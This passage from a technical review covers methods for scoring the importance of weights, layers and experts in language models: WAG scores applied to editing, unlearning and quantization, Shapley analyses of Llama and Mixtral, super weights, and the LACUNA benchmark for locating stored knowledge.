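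Datta and colleagues also tested WAG in several applications, including editing. They computed WAG scores for the new facts in 10% of a data set, picked the feed-forward layer with the highest average rank, and used a newer version of ROME to edit the remaining facts in that layer. Averaged over two models and four data sets, the overall editing score was 3.38% higher than with a layer chosen by tracing. The gains came mainly from Gemma-3-12B, whose score rose from 0.751 to 0.810 on one data set and from 0.576 to 0.621 on another. On Llama-3.2-3B the changes were tiny, and on one data set the score fell from 0.814 to 0.803. Because WAG chose one layer for all facts in this test, the result fits the earlier finding about golden layers but doesn't show that WAG can locate individual facts.

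For unlearning, they restricted an existing method to the 75% of layers with the highest scores on the data to forget. One measure of forgetting is close to 1 when the model assigns similar probabilities to right and wrong answers. Ranking layers by the absolute value of WAG raised this measure from 0.497 to 0.589 on Llama and from 0.289 to 0.360 on Gemma. Unlearning was also 1.2 times faster on Llama and 2.6 times faster on Gemma. They compared this approach only with updating every layer, so a random 75% might have done as well. They also tested only the model's answers, which may not show whether the information was removed, since Boglioni and colleagues showed that a model can stop giving information that it still stores.

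The quantization test has better controls. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. Datta and colleagues kept 5% or 10% of the weight groups in each matrix at 16 bits and reduced the rest to 4 bits. The table gives the average share of coding problems solved.

| Groups kept at 16 bits | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Largest weights | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon score | 34.8% | 52.4% |
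| WAG, absolute value | 35.2% | 53.3% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon and WAG combined | 36.1% | 53.6% |

WAG beat random choice by six points on Llama but only one on Gemma. Its lead over the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, which uses curvature but no gradient, was smaller than its standard error on both models. Combining the two gave the best average, which is weak evidence for a removal score with both a gradient and a curvature term.

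### What larger players have shown

Shapley studies of layers and experts can delete components and measure the effect directly, so they don't depend on a Taylor expansion. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treated each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a player and used accuracy as the payoff. They removed at most four neighbouring layers at a time, which reduced the number of configurations for the 64 players in Llama 3 8B from 2^64 to about 250. The three highest-scoring layers received 29% of the total credit in Llama 3 8B, 37% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral 8x7B, and all of them were near the input. Removing any one of these "cornerstone" layers often reduced the model to guessing, while removing any other layer did little harm.

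Because the sampling stays close to the full model, these values estimate importance in a nearly intact network, as the window method for pruning blocks does. Zhang and colleagues also note that a Shapley value alone doesn't show how performance degrades when a layer is missing, so they removed single layers as well.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) scores the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B on three kinds of arithmetic, identifying five languages, and naming capital cities, for nine tasks in total. It uses Multiperturbation Shapley Analysis, which estimates Shapley values by deleting units in random orders. The analysis used 1,000 orders and took almost nine days on one Nvidia A100 chip.

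The scores varied with the task. Experts in the middle layers contributed a lot to arithmetic and very little to naming capitals. In the first six layers, the same experts were important for every task. In the later layers, the scores were similar for tasks of the same kind but differed a lot between kinds.

One expert in Mixtral's second layer dominated on every task. Removing it cut average accuracy from 87.8% by 16%, while removing all seven other experts in the layer did little harm. Zhang and colleagues had identified this layer as a cornerstone, so the expert probably accounts for much of the layer's importance.

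Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to delete, and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the scoring. The intact model solved about 65%. Deleting the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and deleting a single high-scoring expert did about as much damage. Deleting the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. This is good evidence that the scores find experts that matter for mathematics, though a model without its top 40 experts may fail at everything else too. Dixit and colleagues note that the method shows what each unit contributes but not how.

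### Collapse after losing a few weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to guessing. They find these "super weights" with one forward pass, by looking for the rare, very large activations that the weights cause. Size alone doesn't identify a super weight. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, Llama-7B stops producing meaningful text when its one super weight is deleted, but deleting thousands of other outliers, including larger ones, has a much smaller effect.

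Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Deleting one weight from Mistral-7B made its perplexity infinite, and deleting three from Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy on a four-choice test from 80.8% to 25.1%. When they ran 1,000 passages through the small OLMo model, the same nine positions caused the largest activation spikes every time, so the positions depend on the model rather than the text. The five other models lost nothing when the team deleted their largest weights, but they may still have super weights, because the team didn't look for activation spikes in that test.

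Similar results exist for larger units. Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons and masked them one by one while measuring perplexity. Masking three to ten neurons destroyed a model's language ability, and nearly all of these neurons were in the "down" matrices, mostly in the outer layers. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B produces repetitive, uninformative text after losing three of its 6,144 experts.

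Super weights are the clearest examples of parameters whose loss damages a model, but that damage is weak evidence about what knowledge they store. A model that has lost a super weight can't name the capital of France, and it also fails at unrelated tasks, so the weight probably doesn't store that fact. To link a weight to a particular behaviour, a researcher has to show that deleting it harms that behaviour much more than others.

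### Why a ranked list is not yet a mechanism

Very different arrangements of weights can produce the same Shapley values. Suppose a behaviour depends on two weights, and the payoff of a subset of weights is the share of the behaviour that remains when only that subset is present.

| Arrangement | Weight 1 alone | Weight 2 alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
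| Each does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Shapley values are identical in all three rows, although an engineer would treat the weights very differently in each case. (The signs of the interactions are the reverse of those in the removal game, where the payoff is damage.)

The interaction column separates the three cases, so someone who favours Shapley scores can argue that researchers should also report interactions. The Taylor expansion can get the sign of an interaction wrong, so researchers would have to measure interactions by actually deleting weights on a shortlist.

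Even a complete list of interactions would not show what the weights compute. An explanation of the Space Needle example would have to specify which vectors carry the name into a layer, what the layer's weights add in response, and how later layers turn that into "Seattle". It would then predict new results, for example that copying in the vector for the Eiffel Tower at the right place should make the model answer "Paris". A removal score predicts only how the loss changes when weights are removed.

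A ranking can still be useful for narrowing billions of weights down to a few worth studying. For example, Yu and colleagues connected super weights to specific large activations. Subramanian and colleagues then found that training only super weights ruins a model, while LoRA works without changing them. They suggest that super weights act as fixed amplifiers and that LoRA adjusts the signals that reach them. This partial explanation came from experiments on activations and training, not from the ranking. Comparing rankings across tasks can also be informative, as in Mixtral, where tasks share early experts but use specialised later ones.

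*LACUNA* provides a direct test of whether parameter scores can locate knowledge. It stored the details of the three groups of people to be forgotten in a known 15% of the eligible weights, so a random choice would be right 15% of the time. A researcher could score the weights on questions about those people, take the top 15% and count how many are correct. The true locations are scattered at random, so a method couldn't succeed just by favouring a good layer. Comparing WAG, a diagonal score and a blockwise Shapley score on the same questions would also show whether the interaction terms help to find stored facts.
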